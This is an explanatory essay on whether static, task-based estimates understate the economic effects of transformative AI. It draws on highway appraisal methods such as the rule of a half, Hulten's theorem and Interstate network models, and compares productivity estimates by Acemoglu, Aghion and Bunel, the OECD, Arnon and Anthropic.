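# Do Static Cost-Benefit Estimates Understate the Economic Effects of Transformative AI? The Evidence from Highway Appraisal

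## What is a static appraisal, and what might it miss?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a public project is worth its price. Analysts put a money value on each of the project's effects and compare the total with the cost. For roads, most of the benefit they count is usually the value of the time travellers save. An appraisal is static when it multiplies current activity by the cost saved per unit of activity and assumes that the structure of the economy stays the same.

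Many economists estimate the economic effect of AI by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do by the cost it saves on each. Critics object that this leaves out the gains that come when firms, workers and whole networks reorganize around a new technology. Economists can test this objection on highways, because they have appraised them for a long time and can look back at what happened.

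### A road, worked through

Suppose a town builds a bypass. People already make 10,000 trips a day on the old road, one person to a car, and the bypass cuts six minutes from each trip. At $20 an hour, six minutes are worth $2, so these travellers gain $20,000 a day. The hourly figure is close to the $21.80 that Caltrans, California's transport department, lists for local personal travel. The $20,000 is an estimate of what people would pay to arrive sooner, though nobody actually pays it. Economists base such estimates on surveys and on choices such as whether to take a toll road.

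The quicker road also attracts 2,000 trips that nobody made before, and these are harder to value. Someone who stayed at home when the journey cost $2 more, and now goes, must gain something between nothing and $2. If the newcomers are spread evenly across that range, which amounts to assuming that the demand curve is a straight line, their average gain is $1. That adds $2,000 and brings the total to $22,000 a day. Economists call this the rule of a half, or rule of half. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), part of the British government's appraisal guidance, gives it as:

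benefit = ½ × (T0 + T1) × (P0 − P1)

T0 and T1 are the number of trips before and after the change, and P0 and P1 are the cost of a trip before and after. For the bypass, the formula gives ½ × 22,000 × $2, or $22,000.

To compare this daily benefit with the cost of building the road, analysts add it up over the road's life. The US Department of Transportation, or USDOT (2024), suggests a 30-year life for a new highway and tells its grant applicants to discount future benefits by 3.1% a year. At that rate, a constant benefit of $22,000 a day for 30 years is worth about $155 million today, not counting crashes avoided or fuel burned.

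New traffic can also slow the road down again. If the 2,000 newcomers cause enough congestion that everybody saves four minutes instead of six, the daily benefit drops to about $14,700, which is less than the $20,000 an analyst would have reported by ignoring the newcomers. Holding behaviour fixed can therefore push an estimate up as well as down. For that reason, USDOT asks applicants to allow for this "induced demand" on congested roads. A road that fills up again is not necessarily worthless, though. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), which examines the British methods, points out that the people making the new trips chose to make them and so must benefit.

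The straight-line assumption causes little error when costs change a little. When costs change a lot and the demand curve is steep at high prices and flat at low ones, as economists usually draw it, the rule of a half overstates the benefit. Suppose the cost of a trip falls from $10 to $2 and people keep spending the same total on travel, so that daily trips rise from 10,000 to 50,000. An analyst who ignores the new trips would report a gain of $80,000 a day, and the rule of a half would give $240,000. The true gain, the area under the demand curve between the two costs, is about $161,000. These errors matter for any technology that might cut some costs by four fifths, including AI.

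The rule also needs a cost both before and after the change. A town's first tram line has no "before" cost, and the Department for Transport's *Appraisal Of New Modes* offers separate methods for such cases. The same problem arises with any product that people could not buy until the technology arrived.

### Before, after, and Fogel's social savings

Economists call an estimate ex ante if they make it before a project opens or a technology arrives, and ex post if they make it after some years of use. Ex post estimates are better evidence, but the analyst still has to guess what would have happened without the project or technology.

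An ex ante estimate can be wrong because the forecast was bad, as when planners expect 12,000 trips and drivers make 9,000, or because the method omitted a channel that produced a real gain. Only the second error supports the critics of static appraisal, and a gap between predicted and measured benefits does not by itself show which error occurred. Repeating the original calculation with actual traffic helps to separate them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Transportation Improvements and the Economy*, an American report from about 2004, recommended repeat analyses of past projects, some of them decades after completion. In 2026 the British panel was still asking for more such work, on schemes that did better than their appraisals as well as those that did worse.

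Robert Fogel, an economic historian who studied the effect of railways on the American economy, used a related measure called social savings, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without the new transport. After the bypass opens, there are 12,000 trips a day, each of which would cost $2 more by the old road, so the social savings are $24,000 a day. This is more than the rule of a half gives because it counts the full $2 for each new trip, even though those travellers would have stayed at home rather than pay it. The same six-minute saving is therefore worth $20,000, $22,000 or $24,000 a day, depending on which trips the analyst counts and how. Fogel's measure overstates the benefit of new trips, but it may understate other benefits because it assumes that cheaper transport did not change how farms and factories produced.

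### One market or the whole economy

The bypass calculation is a partial equilibrium analysis, which means it follows only the market for travel and holds the rest of the economy fixed. A general equilibrium analysis lets all prices, workers and firms adjust together. It often gives the same total benefit but shows it going to different people. Suppose a haulier saves $2 on a delivery, competition forces the haulier to charge the shop $2 less, and the shop lowers its prices to match. The customer ends up with the $2, and adding up separate gains for the haulier, the shop and the customer would count the same saving three times.

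According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.1 Wider Economic Impacts Appraisal* (2026), this reasoning holds if the economy works efficiently. The gains to travellers then capture the whole effect on welfare, and the knock-on effects cancel out. Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change*, describe most current appraisal as a "short cut" of this kind. Analysts measure benefits in the transport market alone, though in principle they should use the trips and costs that would result after every other market had adjusted.

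The short cut fails where taxes, market power or spillovers between firms distort the economy. It also fails where the road changes what stands at either end of it enough to alter travel in turn. Nellthorp and colleagues work on that second problem, which British appraisers call land use change. If the bypass leads a supermarket to open in the next town, the town becomes more worth visiting, and the ordinary rule of a half, which deals only in the cost of getting there, has no term for the improvement. Their extended rule adds one:

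½ × (x1 − x0) × (T0 + T1)

where x is the money value, per trip, of what the destination offers. If the supermarket made every bypass trip worth 50 cents more, with traffic as before, the daily benefit would rise by $5,500, or a quarter. The 50 cents is made up, and that is the weakness of the method at present: Nellthorp and colleagues have the formula but no standard values to put into it. The Department for Transport's view is that nobody can tell in advance whether the missing piece would raise or lower an estimate.

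Official practice is no longer purely static, at least in Britain. The ministry sorts appraisals into three levels. Level 1 assumes that homes and workplaces stay where they are and counts the direct benefits. Level 2 adds wider economic impacts that can be estimated without modelling relocation, mainly agglomeration gains, the extra productivity that firms and workers get from being near, or easily reached by, many others. Level 3 models relocation or uses a separate economic model. Unless the promoters of a scheme can show otherwise, the ministry assumes that every job the scheme brings to a place is a job lost somewhere else.

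### Three meanings of "static"

An appraisal can be static in several senses, and an argument that is sound for one of them may be wrong for another.

A static appraisal can hold behaviour fixed, assuming that the same people make the same trips, or the same clerks handle the same number of claims, at lower cost. The $20,000 figure for the bypass is static in this sense, but the rule of a half is not, because it allows for extra trips.

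A static appraisal can let people travel more while still assuming that firms keep the same sites, warehouses and working methods. The Federal Highway Administration gives examples of firms that reorganised. Polaroid, the camera maker, used faster and more reliable transport in Europe to close warehouses and ship from a few central ones, saving a net $6.9 million a year. Ford set up four "mixing centers" between its factories and dealers, aiming to cut average delivery time from 72 days to 15.

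An appraisal may already include savings like these. Polaroid replaced warehouses with extra lorry journeys, and would pay up to what each one saved in storage. If the traffic forecast includes the extra lorries, and the demand curve reflects what Polaroid would pay for them, the rule of a half already counts the gain. The appraisal misses the gain if forecasters leave those lorries out. It also misses the gain if analysts value only the haulier's time and fuel and ignore the owner of the goods, which was the Federal Highway Administration's main complaint about the models of its day.

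A static appraisal of AI would assume that an office buys the software and changes nothing else. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a model by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which firms at first underuse abundant machine expertise, because their workflows are designed to avoid hard, non-routine problems and managers are slow to change them. Firms benefit from the expertise later, once managers redesign the work. This result is theoretical, but it describes what an estimate based on today's workflows could miss.

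Finally, an appraisal can assume that the technology will not improve. This hardly matters for a road, since a bypass has the same number of lanes ten years after it opens. But AI systems improve, so an estimate that counts only the tasks current systems can do may be out of date within a few years, even if it accounts carefully for changes in behaviour and organisation. Highways offer almost no guidance here. If an AI estimate is too low because the models got better, the error is in the technology forecast, and a more elaborate general equilibrium analysis would not have fixed it.

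Road appraisals and AI estimates also measure different things. Road appraisals measure welfare, meaning the value of a change to the people it affects, which includes the six minutes a pensioner saves on the way to the beach. AI estimates usually measure GDP or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Neither measure includes the pensioner's time saving. The AI estimates often use Hulten's theorem, which converts cost savings into TFP for an efficient economy.

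### What counts as transformative AI

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda for economists by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, collects competing definitions of transformative AI, some of which describe an outcome. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A numerical definition, drawn from a later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, requires output to grow at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

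Other definitions describe what the AI can do. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's definition is AI that can perform 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of systems that match or surpass the best human minds in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Agrawal and colleagues used Amodei's phrase as one description of the technology that economists at a September 2025 conference were asked to assume existed.

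If AI counts as transformative only once growth reaches 30%, then any estimate of a percentage point or two is too low by definition. It is fairer to define transformative AI by what the systems can do, and then estimate how much growth follows. But a capability threshold could be met without rapid growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues remark that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. That happened over two centuries, as new tasks replaced the old ones, and growth never came near 30%.

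### The claim under test

Task-based estimates of AI's economic effect resemble road appraisals because both multiply the number of existing activities by the cost saved on each. Road appraisals are said to have missed gains from networks, agglomeration and reorganisation, so AI estimates probably miss similar gains and are too low.

AI estimates may not resemble road appraisals closely enough to share their errors. A road has a fixed capacity and the time it saves is easy to measure, while the saving on an AI-assisted task is uncertain and the technology keeps changing. If the two are too different, AI estimates could still be too low, but the highways would not be evidence for it.

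Road appraisals may not have missed much. In 2026 the British panel judged that the official methods, including wider impacts, are comprehensive enough to capture the important effects of transport projects, and it advised against adding more detail in general. It did consider tipping points, the possibility most favourable to the critics. No firm will move to a run-down district unless others do, until better transport pushes the district past a threshold and a cluster forms that would survive even if the transport got worse again. Appraisers who extrapolate from small changes would miss a jump like that. But the panel thinks such jumps almost always need other policies besides transport, and that a project's size alone is not a reason to expect one.

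In support of the critics, the Federal Highway Administration reported that researchers had found conventional analysis to understate benefits by 10% to 40%, mainly because it left out gains to producers with some power over their prices. It also argued that two improvements made together often yield more than the sum of their separate benefits. Its preliminary study of 30 freight corridors suggested adding about 15% for the benefits to owners of goods, though the data on trucking rates and congestion were patchy. These figures are old and come from a highway agency. Even at face value, a 40% correction would raise an AI estimate of 1% extra output to only 1.4%, far short of an industrial revolution.

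## How do task-based estimates arrive at AI's effect on the economy?

The best-known task-based estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If an economy produces $100 of goods now, AI would let the same workers and machines produce at most $100.66 in ten years.

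### Acemoglu's calculation

Of every $100 of GDP, Acemoglu attributes about $19.90 to tasks that AI could do or help with, which economists call exposed tasks. Firms will not bother with AI where it costs more than it saves, so he assumes that within ten years they will find it worthwhile for 23% of the exposed tasks. That leaves $4.58. On those tasks he expects costs to fall by 14.4% on average, which saves 66 cents:

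0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Multiplying in this way is legitimate where Hulten's theorem holds, which roughly means in an efficient economy and for small changes.

When Acemoglu first circulated the paper in 2024, AI had not yet been observed spreading through a whole economy, so he took his inputs from narrower studies. The exposure figure is based on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who classified tasks by how much of the work a language model could do to a high standard. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from using it for only that share of the tasks it could do.

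Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging two studies, one of people doing professional writing with ChatGPT and one of customer service agents using a program that suggested replies. The average saving was 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the first draft of his paper, quotes a result of 0.71% because that draft put labour's share slightly higher, at 57%.

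Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. Both studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn, since a customer's problem is either solved or not and the program can train on thousands of past cases. In other work, the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of whether somebody decided well. Acemoglu expects AI to save less there, which lowers his estimate to 0.53%, equivalent to cutting the average saving by about a fifth.

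GDP should rise by more than TFP because firms invest more when investment becomes more productive. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 57%, Acemoglu's two TFP figures imply a GDP gain of roughly 0.9% to 1.2% over the decade.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got an answer ten times as large. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, assume that 60% of the economy is exposed, that firms will find AI worthwhile for half of that, that it saves 40% of labour costs, and that labour is 57% of the total:

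0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. They use Acemoglu's method, so their estimate differs from his only because of the inputs. Their share of tasks exposed to AI is 3 times his, their share of those tasks worth automating is 2.2 times his, and their labour saving is 1.5 times his, which together make their estimate about ten times as large. When they try the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

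Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is the least reliable of the three. It comes from a study that rated the abilities people need at work instead of the tasks they do. The study reported exposure as a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar. The task-based ratings they cite for advanced economies give 18.5% to 20%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

But those ratings can be read in more than one way. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, starts from the same ratings as Acemoglu but finds 40% of GDP exposed to AI instead of 20%. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks by whether AI could do none of the work, up to half of it, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. To make comparisons easier, they gave these five bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu treated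 the scores as percentages, so he took the middle band to be tasks where AI could do only half the work and left it out. Arnon counts that band at 70%, the midpoint of its range, and the next one at 95%, where Acemoglu uses 75%. If Arnon is right, Acemoglu's estimate, the most cited one, leaves out half of the exposed economy.

Arnon keeps the 23% and starts with a labour saving of 25%, which he expects to reach 40% over the coming decades. He also accounts for how quickly firms adopt the tools, based on earlier technologies such as the personal computer. He estimates that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 at its peak in the early 2030s.

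OECD estimates by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief fall between those of Acemoglu and those of Aghion and Bunel. Their 2024 paper *Miracle or Myth* estimates that AI will raise annual TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points. It assumes that AI saves about 30% on the tasks where firms use it, so the range implies that firms will use it on about 8% to 20% of the economy's activity, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) later estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 points in highly exposed countries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) examines 65 US industries individually and estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points of TFP, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

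In November 2025 Anthropic based an estimate on records of actual AI use instead of expert ratings. It used its AI model, Claude, to estimate from 100,000 anonymised conversations how long a professional would need for each task without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saved was about 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

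Anthropic is relying on its own product's estimates to value that product, which calls for some suspicion. It did test Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the true times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, and the developers knew far more about the work. A more serious problem is that the 80% excludes any time people spend checking and fixing the answer after the transcript ends. The assumption of universal adoption matters at least as much. If firms adopted AI for only 23% of these tasks, as in Acemoglu's calculation, the 1.1 points would shrink to about 0.25.

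Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani had published a figure of similar size in 2023. They expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the ten years after firms have widely adopted it, so their decade starts later than Acemoglu's.

| Estimate | Share of the economy affected | Saving on that share | Extra TFP growth, points a year |
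|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% × 23% = 4.6% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% × 23% = 9.2%, rising later | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.15 on average to 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 8% to 20% | about 30% of cost | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | all tasks common in its sample | about 80% of time | about 1.1 |

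The highest figure in the table is about 16 times the lowest. Gains from new products, faster innovation or reorganised firms cannot explain much of this gap, because the estimates mostly leave them out. Arnon says he does not count new products or innovation, Aghion and Bunel set aside AI's role in producing ideas, and Anthropic acknowledges that its model cannot predict how firms will restructure.

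Part of the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates comes from the formula. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of cost saved, so an 80% saving would count as 80%. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of the ratio between the time a task takes without AI and the time it takes with AI. An 80% saving makes that ratio 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, so it counts as 161%. The choice of formula hardly matters for small savings (14.4% becomes 15.5%). It matters for large ones because Anthropic's formula lets the number of tasks grow, assuming that people will do enough more of every task AI speeds up to keep total spending on it the same. Letting the number of trips grow in this way doubled the estimated gain when the cost of a trip fell from $10 to $2.

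### How the 2024 inputs have aged

The 23% figure has held up worst. Aghion and Bunel objected to it within months of the first draft, because it holds the price of AI fixed for a decade and because it describes computer vision. Buying a system to inspect parts on a production line is not much like giving office staff a chatbot. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves calculated how the share of tasks worth automating would grow as costs fell. If costs fall 22% a year, a rate Aghion and Bunel take from data on the price of computing, the share reaches about 50% within ten years. If they fall 50% a year, it reaches about 80%.

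Firms can be slow to adopt tools that would pay for themselves, so the worthwhile share is an upper limit on adoption within the decade. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of US workers had used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Earlier technologies such as the personal computer reached 40% to 50% of workers by the end of their first decade. These figures count every user, including someone who drafts one email a week with ChatGPT, so they do not measure the share of work that AI does.

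Exposure is harder to update because nobody has simply repeated the original ratings for current models. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in its earlier work. A count of tasks can overstate or understate Claude's share of a job. Claude covers only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one of them is reading and entering data, which takes up most of the day. It covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the hours of work at the laboratory bench. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) ran from April, over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. However, the respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment.

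METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle, which is related to exposure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the human testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.

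Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, and would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the recorded human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

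When Acemoglu first published his estimate, no model could do a day's work unsupervised, and now some can. The share of tasks exposed to AI must therefore be larger than ratings from 2023 suggest, at least in software. How much larger is hard to say, because the day-long tasks that models can do are largely software tasks, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

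METR's results also bear on Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new ways to evaluate AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article reports an explanation close to Acemoglu's, that training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. So far this distinction has held up better than his numerical estimates, but it may not hold for long, since Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that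 are hard to score.

The evidence on savings is mixed. The writing study that Acemoglu used tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. In the customer service study, the gain was 14% in the first month but settled at 25% or more, so the short-run figure was too low. METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But the studies of real applications that Arnon collects average only about 25%, and Anthropic mentions a randomised trial on complete software features that found no time saving. Several of the reported gains are in output per hour, which is not the same as cost, since a worker who handles 25% more calls an hour spends 20% less time on each.

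Anthropic lowered its own estimate in the January 2026 report by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, which in its chat app was about 70% for tasks needing less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones. The estimate fell from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for the chat app and 1.0 for software that calls Claude directly. If the tasks within a job are also complements, so that the slow ones hold back the rest, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6 (at an elasticity of substitution of one half).

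According to a footnote in the same report, Anthropic counts only tasks that make up at least 0.02% of its sample, a threshold it chose because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. If it also counted tasks seen as few as 15 times in a million conversations, the estimate would be about 5 points. The estimate therefore depends more on which tasks count as exposed than on how reliably Claude does them.

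### Changing one input at a time

To illustrate the effect of out-of-date inputs, each row of the table changes one input to Acemoglu's formula. The results are not forecasts.

| What changes | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 0.66% |
| Exposed share is 40%, as Arnon reads the ratings | 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 1.3% |
| AI is worthwhile for 50% of exposed tasks | 0.199 × 0.50 × 0.144 | 1.4% |
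| AI is worthwhile for 60% | 0.199 × 0.60 × 0.144 | 1.7% |
| AI is worthwhile for 80% | 0.199 × 0.80 × 0.144 | 2.3% |
| Labour saving is 40% instead of 27% | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.213 | 1.0% |
| Labour saving is 80% | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.427 | 2.0% |

No single change raises the decade's gain above 2.3%. But the inputs are multiplied together, so moderate underestimates of three of them produce a large underestimate of the gain. An exposed share of 40%, a worthwhile share of 60% and a labour saving of 40% together give 5.1%, or about half a percentage point a year, which is within the range in the 2024 OECD paper. That seems to me a more reasonable estimate today than 0.66%, though the 60% is a guess about how fast firms will adopt AI.

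If instead 40% of the economy is exposed, firms use AI for 80% of that, and it saves 80% of labour costs, the formula gives 13.7%, or about 1.3 points a year. Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity added about as much to Europe's productivity growth in the 1920s. This is still far below growth of 30% a year, and the formula is meant for small changes, so it is less reliable for savings that large.

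All of these increases come from newer data about the same kind of activity, with firms and networks held fixed. They correct the forecast, so they do not support the critics of static appraisal, even if Acemoglu's estimate is several times too low.

### Reasons for caution, and replies

Acemoglu also cautions that AI will create new tasks as well as speed up old ones, and that some of the new tasks may do harm, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Firms pay for that work, so it adds to GDP even though it can leave people worse off. The error runs in the opposite direction from the pensioner's trip to the beach, where GDP omits a benefit. An estimate could therefore be right about output and still too high as a measure of welfare.

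Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate is much larger, worry that the few large companies controlling much of the data and computing power AI needs could keep new firms out. They think something similar happened after the digital boom of 1995 to 2005, when the companies that had driven the growth came to discourage new entrants.

The replies to Acemoglu mostly concern what he left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with his list of four ways AI can raise productivity and asks why his estimate is so much lower than other economists'. His 0.66% covers two of them, automating tasks that people do now and making people better at the tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements to machines that already do a job and the creation of new tasks. Growth models that give AI a larger role can produce far bigger numbers. In the most extreme scenario of Jones, Sacher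 and colleagues (2026), GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

New tasks are the more important omission over a long period. A list of the tasks people did in 1800 would have contained no software and hardly any of today's medicine, so an estimate based on savings in those tasks could not have come close to the growth that followed. Over ten years the omission is easier to defend, because new kinds of work have usually taken decades to become a large part of the economy. Acemoglu's estimate is explicitly for ten years, so people who quote it as an estimate of AI's long-run effect are going beyond what he calculated.

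## When is a static estimate right, and when does it fail?

Acemoglu justifies his calculation with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, which also underlies the standard road appraisal. When the theorem's conditions hold, the static estimate is right even if people and firms adjust afterwards.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose one industry becomes slightly more productive, so that it makes more from the same inputs. According to Hulten's theorem, the economy's TFP rises by:

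(the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × its productivity gain

If lorry firms sell $600 billion of haulage a year in a $30 trillion economy, their sales are 2% of GDP. If they become 1% more productive, TFP rises by 0.02%, which is worth $6 billion a year. Because the formula uses sales, the shares of all industries add up to more than 100%. Steel, for example, is counted when the mill sells it and again in the price of a car. Counting it twice is correct because a car buyer gains from savings at both the mill and the car plant.

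David Baqaee, an economist who has extended the theorem, explains in an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that analysts using it can ignore how easily buyers find substitutes, how long the supply chains are and how quickly workers change jobs. American electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of about 3% of GDP, so a 1% improvement in either would raise TFP by the same 0.03%.

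*Transport Infrastructure and Policy Evaluation* (Donaldson 2025) applies the theorem to roads by treating a better road as a more productive way of moving things along one stretch. The benefit then depends on how much cheaper travel on that stretch becomes and on the share of total income that people and firms spend on it. The paper counts travel time as spending, so its version measures welfare and includes the pensioner's six minutes. For a small improvement, this is the same calculation as Fogel's social savings.

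### Why rearrangement adds so little

In an efficient economy, the last hour of work or the last lorry journey is worth the same wherever it goes, because if it were worth more somewhere else, somebody could profit by moving it. Moving a few more hours or journeys therefore gains almost nothing.

Suppose 1,000 lorries a day use an eastern road. Other drivers use a western road, which they prefer by anything from a few cents to many dollars a trip. Cutting the cost of a trip on the eastern road by $1 saves the lorries already there $1,000 a day. A driver who preferred the western road by 60 cents now switches and gains 40 cents. If 50 drivers a day switch, with preferences spread evenly between nothing and $1, they gain 50 cents each on average, or $25 a day in total.

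A smaller cut attracts fewer drivers, and each of them gains less, so the gain from switching shrinks much faster than the direct saving. The table assumes that each additional $1 cut attracts another 50 lorries.

| Cut in the cost of a trip | Saving for the 1,000 existing lorries | Gain for lorries that switch | Gain from switching, as a share of the direct saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $100 | $0.25 | 0.25% |
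| $1 | $1,000 | $25 | 2.5% |
| $20 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |

Economists call the direct saving a first-order effect and the gain from switching a second-order effect. The general result is called the envelope theorem. If people have already made their best choice, almost all of the effect of a small change in circumstances is direct, and changing their choice adds very little.

The same reasoning applies to other adjustments. A family that moves to a town because of a small road improvement was already close to moving, so it gains little from the move. When a shop cuts its prices, its customers gain what the shop loses, so the total benefit does not change.

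For larger improvements, the second-order effect matters. Donaldson shows that it equals half the cost saving multiplied by the change in traffic on the improved road, which is the second part of the rule of a half. Even for very large improvements, other responses, such as rerouting, migration and new warehouses elsewhere, affect the total benefit only by changing traffic on that road.

Therefore, in an undistorted economy, a correct traffic forecast already captures the gain from reorganisation in general, including cases like Polaroid's warehouses. But the forecast has to allow for every knock-on effect on prices and locations, and an ordinary demand curve for travel does not, because it holds other prices fixed.

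### A test on the Interstates

*Evaluating Transportation Improvements Quantitatively*, a September 2025 working paper by Treb Allen, Simon Fuchs and Woan Foong Wong, shows when social savings are exact for a whole transport network. In its model, many places trade with each other, workers can live anywhere, and shippers choose the cheapest route by road, rail or water.

Their Proposition 1 covers an economy without traffic congestion or spillovers between people who live near each other. In that economy, a 1% cut in the cost of using a road raises welfare by 1% of the value of the traffic on it. For a small change, this is exactly the social savings figure, even though prices, trade, routes and populations all adjust.

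In March 2025 slides on the same work, Allen and colleagues add the adjustments one at a time. They first let people and trade move, then let shippers change routes, then let them switch between lorry, train and barge. The formula stays the same each time, provided analysts measure the traffic on each mode correctly. Adding congestion changes the formula, and adding spillovers changes it again.

Congestion matters because a driver who joins a busy road slows everybody else down and does not pay for it. Drivers no longer sort themselves efficiently between routes, so a small shift in traffic has a first-order effect. Proposition 2 allows for this:

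gain = ρ × value of traffic on the road × (M_in + M_out)

Here ρ depends on the strength of the spillovers and on how readily buyers switch between goods from different places. M_in and M_out are multipliers for the two ends of the road. They are needed because a better road improves access for the places at its ends, which improves access for their neighbours, and so on through the network, changing congestion and crowding throughout. Without congestion and spillovers, ρ and the sum of the multipliers both equal one, and Proposition 2 reduces to Proposition 1.

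Allen and colleagues applied both methods to the American freight network, which they represent as 704 links between 288 cities, ports and terminals. They assume a place with 10% more people is about 1% more productive but about 3% less pleasant to live in, mainly because space is scarce. Crowding outweighs the productivity gain, so the model's population is more concentrated than would be best.

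Under the traditional method, a 1% cut in the cost of the median Interstate segment raises real income by 0.023%, and the average across all links is 0.028%. These gains are perfectly correlated with traffic because the method defines them that way. Gains under the extended method still have a correlation of 0.938 with traffic, so traffic accounts for about 88% of their variation between links. The extended method gives smaller gains than the traditional one on the busiest corridors, such as the roads into Chicago and Dallas. It makes roads in less populated areas relatively more valuable, because they are less congested and draw people away from crowded places.

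Congestion helps explain the shrinkage. By the paper's figures, when a link's basic cost falls by 1%, its users save only about 0.6% after extra traffic arrives, before counting any effects elsewhere in the network.

These results suggest that a planner who ranks projects by traffic will usually choose well. They do not show that the static total is correct, because the correlation would still be 0.938 if the extended method had halved every gain. Allen and colleagues call the numbers preliminary because they approximated the gains instead of using the formula in Proposition 2. In the revised paper, *From Social Savings to Spatial Equilibrium* (August 2026), Allen, Fuchs and Wong report that the two measures are closely related overall but differ in the level of the gains and in the ranking of some highly valued links.

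The static method overstated the gains on the busiest roads, so the corrections there go against the critics' argument. A popular account can give the opposite impression. For example, the Atlanta Fed's *Getting from Point A to Point B and How to Improve It* (2026) rightly describes how an improvement that makes little difference locally can matter a great deal to the wider network. But the traffic on the improved stretch already reflects much of that importance, since it may include lorries from all over the country.

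### Wedges, and people who live in different places

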